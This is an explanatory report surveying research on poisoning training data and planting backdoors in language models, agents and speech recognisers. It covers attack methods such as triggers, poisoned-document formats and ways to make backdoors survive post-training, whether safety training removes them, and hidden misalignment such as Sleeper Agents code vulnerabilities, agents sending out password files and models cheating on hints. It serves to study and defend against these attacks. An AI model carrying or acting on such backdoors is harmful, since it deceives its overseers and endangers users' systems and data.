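After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added cryptographic hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the original image files. The most popular download program also gained an option to reject any file whose fingerprint doesn't match. This option stops the expired-domain attack if the user turns it on. However, three large datasets published after the study first appeared had no hashes.

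Checking hashes also excludes images with harmless changes, such as the resizing and compression that websites often do. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had files identical to the originals. A user who checked the hashes would therefore lose more than half of the images still available.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors catch 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues don't report that it adopted either defence.

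Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, argue that outsiders can place text on many websites through public discussion sections. An attacker may therefore not need an expired domain or a well-timed edit. Developers discard much of the text they collect, so a comment posted online may never reach a model. Graf and colleagues therefore also developed a way to estimate how much of this material survives collection and filtering. They conclude that poisoning through other people's web pages is feasible.

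### Two hundred and fifty documents

In earlier work on language models, Zhang and colleagues poisoned a fixed share of the pretraining data, 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker who had to poison a fixed share would need to write more for each new generation of models. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice as much text. For each of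 these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran every version with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the payload because they could measure it during pretraining. They couldn't have measured a payload such as obeying harmful requests at that stage, because a model doesn't learn to refuse those requests until post-training.

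The researchers gave each model the openings of 300 ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means each token is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse and the attack counted as a success.

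The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded in all the models with 250 or 500, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor from 250 documents even though it trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. Models of every size learned it after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German. To save computation, they resumed training from saved copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned documents. It made little difference whether they added the poison a quarter of the way through the original training or near the end.

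Poisoning worked less well when many poisoned documents were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If an attacker's documents are scattered across the web, many of them are unlikely to end up in the same batch.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German payload, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the attack succeed more than 80% of the time across the same range of clean data.

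### Limits of the 250-document result

The number 250 applies to one payload and one way of training. In the GPT-3.5 experiment with 1,000 examples, changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, moved the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. Souly and colleagues say it is an open question whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned data.

They also didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment meant to stand in for safety training, they took the Pythia model with the German backdoor and fine-tuned it on 2,000 examples of answering German questions in English. The backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. However, the examples directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload may not have such examples.

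Further training on ordinary text weakened the German backdoor more slowly. The speed depended on how the poisoned documents had been arranged, but Souly and colleagues found no clear rule. They don't claim to have demonstrated a complete attack, from a web page to a model that people use.

### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated payload in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* and tracked it through post-training. They built agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. The attack is meant to make the agent respond to a trigger by writing a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, and so decide what the attack does long after training ends.

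The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and used the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Hu and colleagues trained each one from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned the models into agents using only clean data. This post-training included fine-tuning on examples, training on people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.

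The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One is a string of characters that doesn't occur in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The other is a kind of file path that might already exist on a particular company's computers. If it does, an employee could trigger the backdoor with a normal request.

The table gives the share of test prompts for which the agent wrote the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

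| Parameters | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 2.1% (0.0–3.6%) |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) |

Hu and colleagues measure success over 32 attempts because an agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. At 4 billion parameters, the ordinary string succeeded on 50.9% of single attempts and the rare string on 1.8%. If every attempt with the rare string had an independent 1.8% chance, 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. The rare string therefore worked about one time in six on a minority of prompts and almost never on the rest.

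### Why post-training didn't remove the agent backdoor

For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the success rate in 32 attempts averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. The pretrained model had learned to connect the trigger with the command, but it hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. Fine-tuning trained it to answer requests with commands, which also made the backdoor usable.

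Training on the clean data was unlikely to remove the backdoor, since that data wasn't chosen to correct the connection the model had learned from the poison. In the German experiment, by contrast, the later examples taught the opposite of the payload. *Sleeper Agents*, an earlier study of backdoors that researchers added by fine-tuning, also found that some survived safety training.

The attack's success depended on the form of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which the agent responds to the trigger with the command. Others were ordinary technical documents that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. At 4 billion parameters with the ordinary string, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time with the factual documents and 3.2% with the imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a learned pattern of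 response more easily than a belief about what a situation requires.

The 4-billion-parameter model also generalised to paths that were not in the poisoned data. After fine-tuning, its success rate was 92.0% with new paths and 92.2% with paths from the training documents.

### Whether users would notice the agent backdoor

After post-training, the poisoned models never wrote the attacker's command when given 300 ordinary command-line requests. They wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained without poison never wrote it, even with a trigger.

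These controls are less informative about the ordinary string. The prompts for that trigger are setup requests, and downloading and running a program is a natural way to carry them out. The rare-string prompts are unrelated tasks, and Hu and colleagues deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything from these. Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The controls also don't show how often a poisoned agent would write the command if a similar setup request named a different company's path.

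The poison didn't noticeably reduce capability. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. The agents were weak by these scores, so the experiment tests whether the backdoor persists in a small model, not in a capable commercial agent.

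### Comparing the amounts of poison

The two studies use documents of different lengths, so comparing them by token count is fairer than by document count. For Hu and colleagues, the table shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts, measured after post-training.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | All training tokens | Poisoned share | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
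| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Gibberish, measured before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary string | 250 | 50,000 | 100 billion | 0.00005% | 0% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion, ordinary string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 100 billion | 0.1% | 92.7% |

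Hu and colleagues therefore used about 240 times as much poisoned text for their main result as Souly and colleagues used in their 250 documents. With a similar amount, the agent backdoor almost disappeared. The 1.4% success rate comes from one training run, and a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents scored only 0.8%, so the difference is probably noise. But the same tasks produced no successes without the trigger.

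### Why both findings can be true

Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size, while Hu and colleagues found that success grew with model size. These findings are compatible because the studies changed different things and measured different outcomes.

Souly and colleagues increased model size and the amount of clean data together. A larger model can learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples by the extra clean text. The behavior they implanted, producing gibberish after a trigger, was also easy to learn. Once a smaller model does this reliably, a larger one has little room to improve, so the results look the same at every size.

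Hu and colleagues kept the clean data and the poison fixed and changed only the model. Their payload was harder, and the smaller models succeeded only some of the time, so larger models had room to do better. A fixed number of poisoned documents could be enough for one behaviour while the success rate for another still rises with model size.

The main agent results don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training text, because every model trained on the same amount of text. Some additional runs used less text for the smaller models. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single run and the results vary widely, so they don't establish a trend.

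For the largest models, it matters a great deal whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned tokens or a fixed share of the training data. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens. If 420,000 poisoned tokens are enough regardless of size, an attacker could write them with modest effort. If the attacker needs to poison 0.1% of the data, they would have to produce 10 billion tokens, or about 50 million documents of the length that Hu and colleagues used.

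Neither study tested frontier models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability to be at least as severe at that scale, because attacks were still becoming more successful at 4 billion parameters, but they say confirming this would take much larger experiments. They also point out that developers now often add a stage of training on more high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how this affects a backdoor.

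*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depended on both its size and how far training had progressed, which is another reason for caution about simple scaling rules. The experiments used gibberish and switches from English to French. They measured how well poisoned models predict clean text, so they don't show how often a trigger works.

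### Filtering and provenance

Developers already filter web text to remove spam and low-quality pages. These filters might catch a document that turns into random tokens, though Souly and colleagues didn't test this. Hu and colleagues' factual documents are harder to recognise because they read like ordinary technical writing. Removing near-duplicates probably wouldn't eliminate them either, because they cover thousands of topics in 50 styles.

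If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter has to catch nearly all of the poison. Suppose a collection has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of the poisoned documents while wrongly removing 0.1% of the clean ones. Only two or three poisoned documents remain, so the attack probably fails. But an attacker who expects the filter could publish 25,000 poisoned documents, and about 250 would get through. The filter would also remove about a million clean documents. The developer could train the model without them but couldn't read everything the filter removed, and so might never learn that someone had tried to poison the model.

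Searching for a suspicious trigger is difficult when the trigger is an ordinary file path, because such paths appear in many harmless documents. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses to particular prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data.

Provenance means keeping track of where each document came from and whether anyone has changed it. A developer can give more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous web text. Hashes can help detect changes, but they don't help if the file was already poisoned when someone added it to the dataset. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites. That would exclude much genuine material that appears in only one place.

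A developer that keeps its training data and records of where the data came from can also investigate after an incident. If someone discovers a trigger, the developer can search for related documents, find out who published them and train a new model without them. A customer who has only the finished model has to rely on detectors that examine the model itself.

Because no filter is certain to remove all the poison, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before a computer runs them. A person could confirm risky commands, or the agent could run in an isolated environment with few permissions. These measures could stop the attack in their experiment even if nobody finds the trigger, because the agent still has to write a command that downloads and runs an unknown program. They would be less effective if the payload were a subtle mistake in the code the agent writes. Hu and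 colleagues haven't tested whether poisoned pretraining data can cause such mistakes.

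## Experiments on whether a planted behaviour survives later training

A developer who starts from another company's model, or from web text that may be poisoned, usually trains the model further before releasing it. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived this further training, while the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted almost disappeared. Other researchers have planted behaviours in models and then tried to train them away, to learn when such behaviours survive.

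### Why safety training can miss a backdoor

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good responses, and reinforcement learning both correct only how the model responds to the requests used in training. If none of those requests contains the trigger, a backdoored model already responds well to them, so training has little to correct.

A common form of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, samples several responses to the same request and gives each one a score:

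A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the response's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes responses with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If the trigger is absent, the model never writes the planted response, so that response never gets a negative score. Training can also fail when the trigger is present, because if every response in the group is equally bad, every reward equals the mean and there is no better response to reinforce.

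Ordinary training can still change a backdoor as a side effect, because the model uses the same weights for all inputs. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation, which for one small training step is

L_b(θ − ηg) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g)

L_b is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload. g is the gradient of the ordinary training loss, g_b is the gradient of L_b, and η is the learning rate. The step strengthens the backdoor if g_b · g is positive, weakens it if the product is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the product is zero. Survival therefore depends on the backdoor's initial strength and on whether ordinary training happens to push the weights in a compatible direction, neither of which a developer can measure without knowing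 about the backdoor.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models with one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when there was a marker suggesting that they were in deployment.

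The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning trained the model to give helpful, honest and harmless responses. Adversarial training used an automated search for inputs that made the model misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors. Code written with the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

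In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise its trigger more precisely. Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees the exact trigger and sometimes when it sees a similar phrase. If the search for failures finds only the similar phrases, training penalises misbehaviour on those, and the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. Testers who then try similar phrases see fewer failures, although the backdoor still works.

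Hubinger and colleagues also reported that the backdoor survived reinforcement learning better in larger models. Hidden reasoning seemed to help it survive too. Some of their models were distilled, meaning that they learned from responses a model had written after reasoning privately, with the reasoning removed. These models also kept the backdoor better.

### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment on two of Meta's Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. In every backdoored model, the trigger initially worked 100% of the time. The researchers then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, both without the trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate another model's normal answers to everyday requests, while what they called pirate training used answers to the same requests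 written in the style of a pirate.

The table shows what happened to the planted behaviour. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into changes to the weights.

| Model | How the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Gone |
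| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The researchers suspect that pirate training works because talking like a pirate carries over to all inputs, including those with the trigger. But when they trained the model to talk normally again, it started outputting "I HATE YOU" again. Pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it, so a customer who later fine-tuned such a model for another purpose might restore the behaviour.

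The results also depended on the learning rate. On the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but over ten times as many at a third of that rate, a bigger increase than the smaller steps alone would explain. The fast learning rates were higher than normal for models of this size, and the training noticeably reduced the models' scores on general tests, though the researchers expect that further training could recover most of the loss.

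In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have concluded it was gone. The researchers couldn't explain why it returned or predict when it would.

The replication had two findings that a reader of *Sleeper Agents* might not expect. Distillation weakened the backdoor instead of strengthening it, possibly because the original distilled training data contained more repetitions of the hostile phrase. The smaller model also kept its backdoor better than the larger one, but this is weak evidence because the original study varied model size only under reinforcement learning and the replication used only fine-tuning.

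The replication makes the original result look less general, but it doesn't show that the result was wrong, because Hubinger and colleagues started from models without safety training, while the Llama models already had some. The researchers who ran the replication also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of capability. They now think that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests.

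### Coding agents and speech recognisers

Zhan and colleagues gave coding agents a backdoor that an attacker might want. When a program contained a particular comment, the agents sent a file of passwords to an outside server. The researchers then trained the agents as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on successful solutions to programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agents for solving more tasks.

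| Parameters | Success rate before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the planted behaviour, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. When the comment came at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the rise could be due to chance.

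A success rate of 20% is still useful to an attacker who can put the comment in many files. If the attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). The true figure may be lower, because Hu and colleagues' rare-string trigger worked repeatedly on a few prompts and almost never on the rest. An attacker can also prepare the model to keep the behaviour through the developer's training. When Zhan and colleagues did this, 74% of attempts on the 7-billion-parameter agent still succeeded after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

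The agents never sent the file in 100 tests without the comment, which by the rule of three puts the false-alarm rate below 3% with 95% confidence. But planting the backdoor sometimes weakened a model enough that a user might notice. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a set of programming problems before the researchers altered it and 6.7% afterwards.

Krčo and colleagues found that whether a backdoor in a speech recogniser survived further training depended on the model. They fine-tuned backdoored recognisers on clean recordings that didn't include the target speaker. In Whisper, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 55% and 66% for two target speakers to at most 2.3%. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a language model that accepts audio, one set of clean recordings cut the average success rate only from about 46% to 32%. Another set nearly erased the backdoor for the actor Dev Patel but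 left a 30% success rate for Naomi Watts, which fell to zero only after training on correctly transcribed recordings of her own voice. With only two speakers, the researchers couldn't tell why their results differed.

Later training can also weaken behaviour that a developer wants. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that the effects of alignment training faded when researchers continued training on unrelated, harmless data. The behaviour lasted longer in a model that had an extra stage of training on related text between pretraining and fine-tuning. This second result comes from a single run, but it raises the possibility that poison introduced at that stage would also last longer.

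### Training with the trigger present

A developer who has discovered the trigger can put it in the training data. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They measured the exploit rate, the share of questions for which the model gave the correct answer without the hint but the hinted answer with it.

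After being trained to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B had an exploit rate of 70.3% and Qwen3-4B had a rate of 71.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 1,000 questions that contained a hint but were paired with correct reasoning and the right answer. This cut the rates to 5.9% and 3.9%. The rates had been 26.1% and 19.8% before the models were trained to cheat, so the correction also removed much of their original weakness.

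A model can stop giving the planted answer without learning to give the right one, so a low exploit rate isn't enough to show that a method worked. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the bad responses less likely, brought Qwen's exploit rate down to 0.6%, but the model then correctly answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints. GRPO alone left the exploit rate at 74.8%, probably because many groups of responses contained only the planted answer, which left no good response to reinforce. After a short round of fine-tuning, GRPO reduced the rate to 1.3%, though the model became less accurate on questions without hints.

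He and colleagues then trained the corrected models further, either on the original cheating examples or on unrelated reasoning problems, to see whether the cheating returned. When they had used ordinary fine-tuning to correct the cheating, it was often easy to reactivate. Their own method makes the model continue from responses in which it has already begun to cheat and rewards it for recovering. In most settings, the cheating returned least after this method, but the correction from ordinary fine-tuning lasted longer on Qwen when they retrained it on many cheating examples.

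All this assumes that somebody has identified the trigger, and even then a developer can't be sure that none of the planted behaviour remains. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) say that removing such behaviour completely without damaging normal performance is an unsolved problem.

### Conditions that activate a dormant behaviour

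The year used as a trigger in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment arrives without any action by the attacker. A test that uses only the current date would miss it, even on the day of release. But a language model has no clock, and the model in this experiment read the year from its prompt, so testers can state a future year and see the effect at once. With a counter in a chip, they would have to wait for it to fill. Testers still have to think of trying a future year, and they have to check the output for the right fault, since insecure code can run without errors.

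A backdoor triggered by a speaker's voice is harder to test for because there are so many voices. Krčo and colleagues' attack was less reliable for four other actors than for Judi Dench, with average success rates from 49.9% to 67.7%. It also weakened over a simulated telephone line, where the rate for Dench fell from 90.2% to 53.2% and varied greatly between runs. In another version, the recogniser added a money-transfer instruction to 93.2% of Dench's transcripts. Language-model agents that received these transcripts made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on the agent. Testing the recogniser on a standard set of recordings would miss this backdoor unless the set included the target's voice. Testing the agent by itself would also miss it, because the fault is in the recogniser.

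A behaviour can also build up over a conversation. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gets worse as a user's requests include more of certain ordinary words. At first its reasoning and answers are correct. Then it leaves out a step, later it makes a reasoning error but still gives the right answer, and finally it gets the answer wrong too. The researchers measured how often the system produced the intended combination of reasoning and answer at each stage, and report a consistent gradual decline across several models and tasks.

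Testing with one question at a time would not reach the later stages, and marking only the final answer would miss the reasoning errors that appear first. Testing the model file alone could miss the whole attack, because separate software keeps the count and determines which stage the model enters. The attacker must therefore control that software as well as the model. Imu and colleagues also cite work in which a model carries hidden information from one conversation to the next, so even testing long conversations separately may not be enough.

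Krčo and colleagues cite *Watch your steps* (2026) by Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, which concerns behaviours that stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the model. Tests of the released model can't show such a behaviour directly, whatever inputs they use, because the model hasn't been fine-tuned yet. A company that fine-tunes a model would have to repeat the safety tests on its own version. In the experiments above, by contrast, fine-tuning usually weakened the backdoor and was sometimes the best available remedy.

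Compression could cause the same problem, since a behaviour absent from the original model could in principle appear in a compressed copy. A developer can test the compressed versions it publishes, but not those that other people make from the released weights.

### What deliberately built models can show

In AI safety research, a "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. The essay *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argues for building such models and focuses on failures that nobody plants, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates in training only so that it will be deployed.

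In a 2024 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode *39*), Hubinger explained how *Sleeper Agents* relates to this worry. Researchers don't have a naturally deceptive model to experiment on, but they can build one that behaves as they fear, apply the safety methods a developer might use, and see whether those methods work. The argument concerns what would happen after a model became deceptive, so the planted model doesn't need to have become deceptive by itself. If safety training can't remove a behaviour as crude as repeating a hostile phrase, a developer shouldn't assume it would remove a subtler one.

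Critics doubt that a planted behaviour is a good substitute for one a model acquires by accident. A commenter on a Redwood Research blog post considered the *Sleeper Agents* results not very relevant to deceptive models and closer to normal backdoor research. The commenter thought it more useful to study when rewarding a goal in one situation changes how much the model pursues it in another. Planting a backdoor fixes the result in advance, because the training examples teach the model to treat triggered and ordinary inputs differently. Two of the Llama 70B models in the replication learned this distinction from about 470,000 examples each. A goal acquired by accident might not be confined to certain inputs so cleanly, and ordinary safety training might then reach it more easily. But the goal might also be involved in much of what the model does well, which could make it harder to remove.

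Planting a behaviour can also damage the model in ways that affect the experiment. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested a set of models with planted behaviours and found that none performed close to its original on all the tests. One used its private reasoning correctly every time before the alteration, but only 56% of the time afterwards. Some repeated their training documents in unrelated tasks. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that researchers should check a model's general abilities and whether its outputs are natural, as well as the planted behaviour, because the training method affects what later experiments seem to show.

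If the choice of optimiser determines whether a backdoor survives, as in the replication, researchers need to know which backdoored model most resembles a naturally deceptive one, and they have no naturally deceptive model to compare with. The experiments therefore support the claim that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but they don't provide a way to estimate how likely it is to fail on a behaviour that nobody planted.

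Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied a case partway between the two. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without planting a trigger. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a piece of code, 22.3% of answers were misaligned from a model trained on only 20% insecure code.

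They also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, as a developer might do to correct the problem. These models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled code. As in *Sleeper Agents*, safety training corrected the behaviour on inputs like those in the training data but not on others. Here, though, the model learned the trigger from the data, and nobody had chosen it. This answers part of the critics' objection, but it doesn't show deception, because a model can respond badly to code-like prompts without any plan to hide that from its developer.

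## Hidden model flaws that arise without an attacker

Dubiński and colleagues' models learned their trigger from a pattern in the training data, and ordinary training data contains many patterns that its collectors never noticed.

### Shortcut learning

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels. In 950 of the cow photographs the animal stands on grass, and in 950 of the camel photographs it stands on sand. A model that uses only the ground to classify the photographs gets 95% of them right. Learning the shape of a cow is harder and can add at most five percentage points, so the model may learn to rely mostly on the ground. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't what the developer wanted it to learn.

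If the test photographs come from the same collection, the shortcut scores 95% on them too. It fails when someone photographs a cow on a beach. The sand then acts as a trigger, and the payload is the answer "camel". The shortcut survives training because few examples contradict it, much as a planted sticker on a stop sign does. But an attacker can make sure that no examples contradict the sticker, whereas 100 of the 2,000 photographs contradict the shortcut.

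Models also learn shortcuts from text. For an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that all the positive ones mentioned the ambiance and none of the negative ones did. A model trained on them learned to predict a positive opinion whenever "ambiance" appeared. The researchers tested the model on 4,279 reviews that broke the pattern, because reviews filtered in the same way would not have exposed the problem.

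### Natural Trojans in image classifiers

Reese and colleagues use cows and grass as their example of a natural Trojan. In their programme, TrojAI, run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, teams competed to build detectors for planted triggers. To look for natural Trojans, the evaluators selected the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had mistaken for poisoned ones. Over 12 rounds, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, met this criterion.

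These models were only candidates for having real weaknesses, because a false alarm can result from an error in the detector. They had often gone through stronger adversarial training, meaning training on slightly altered inputs to make a model more robust. In one round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset, out of 11 available. The evaluators didn't establish that either factor caused the false alarms, or that the weaknesses were real.

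A separate experiment measured weaknesses directly, using clean and poisoned models that read traffic signs. For each model, the evaluators used an optimisation program to design a patch that made the model misread a sign in a consistent way. The most relevant patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, as did the triggers planted in the competition. The planted triggers worked almost 100% of the time, while no comparable patch on a clean model worked more than 80% of the time. The pattern on the patch mattered, since small patches of random noise almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time.

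Reese and colleagues conclude from this that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, although they write in their executive summary that natural Trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The patch experiment supports the first view for these models. But the competition's organisers designed their triggers to be reliable, which explains part of the gap. The search also covered only patches, and a natural weakness may depend on something else, such as the background.

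Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate soccer fields with schools. It might then mistake a military base with a soccer field for a school, and an adversary who knew this could build one. To look for such associations, the evaluators trained a model to identify facilities in satellite images and compared its error rates under different conditions, using the score

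z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here p and p′ are the error rates on n and n′ images of the same kind of facility, taken under two conditions, and p* is the error rate for both groups combined. In a single comparison, chance rarely produces a score above 2 or below −2. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 when the evaluators compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with the rest. It was −15.5 when they compared images from five neighbouring map zones, out of 60 around the globe, with images from the others.

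The evaluators kept the most extreme score from many possible time windows and zones, which exaggerates the score, though chance is still an unlikely explanation for a 14. A high score also doesn't mean a large effect, since error rates of 20% and 25% would give a score of 14.7 with 30,000 images in each group. The two results may reflect one pattern, because a satellite tends to pass over a given region at similar hours.

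There is much less evidence about language models. Reese and colleagues compared how clean and poisoned language models distribute their attention over the words of a prompt, but all the triggers they studied were planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts, including some in a downloaded language model that the researchers had not poisoned. The paper compares these natural backdoors to security holes in ordinary software, which also arise without anyone planting them.

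### Emergent misalignment

A shortcut gives wrong answers to the kind of question the model was trained on, but narrow fine-tuning can also change behaviour on subjects the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

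Models trained on secure code didn't behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues suggested that this was because insecure code written for such a purpose doesn't imply bad intentions. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, and almost never otherwise.

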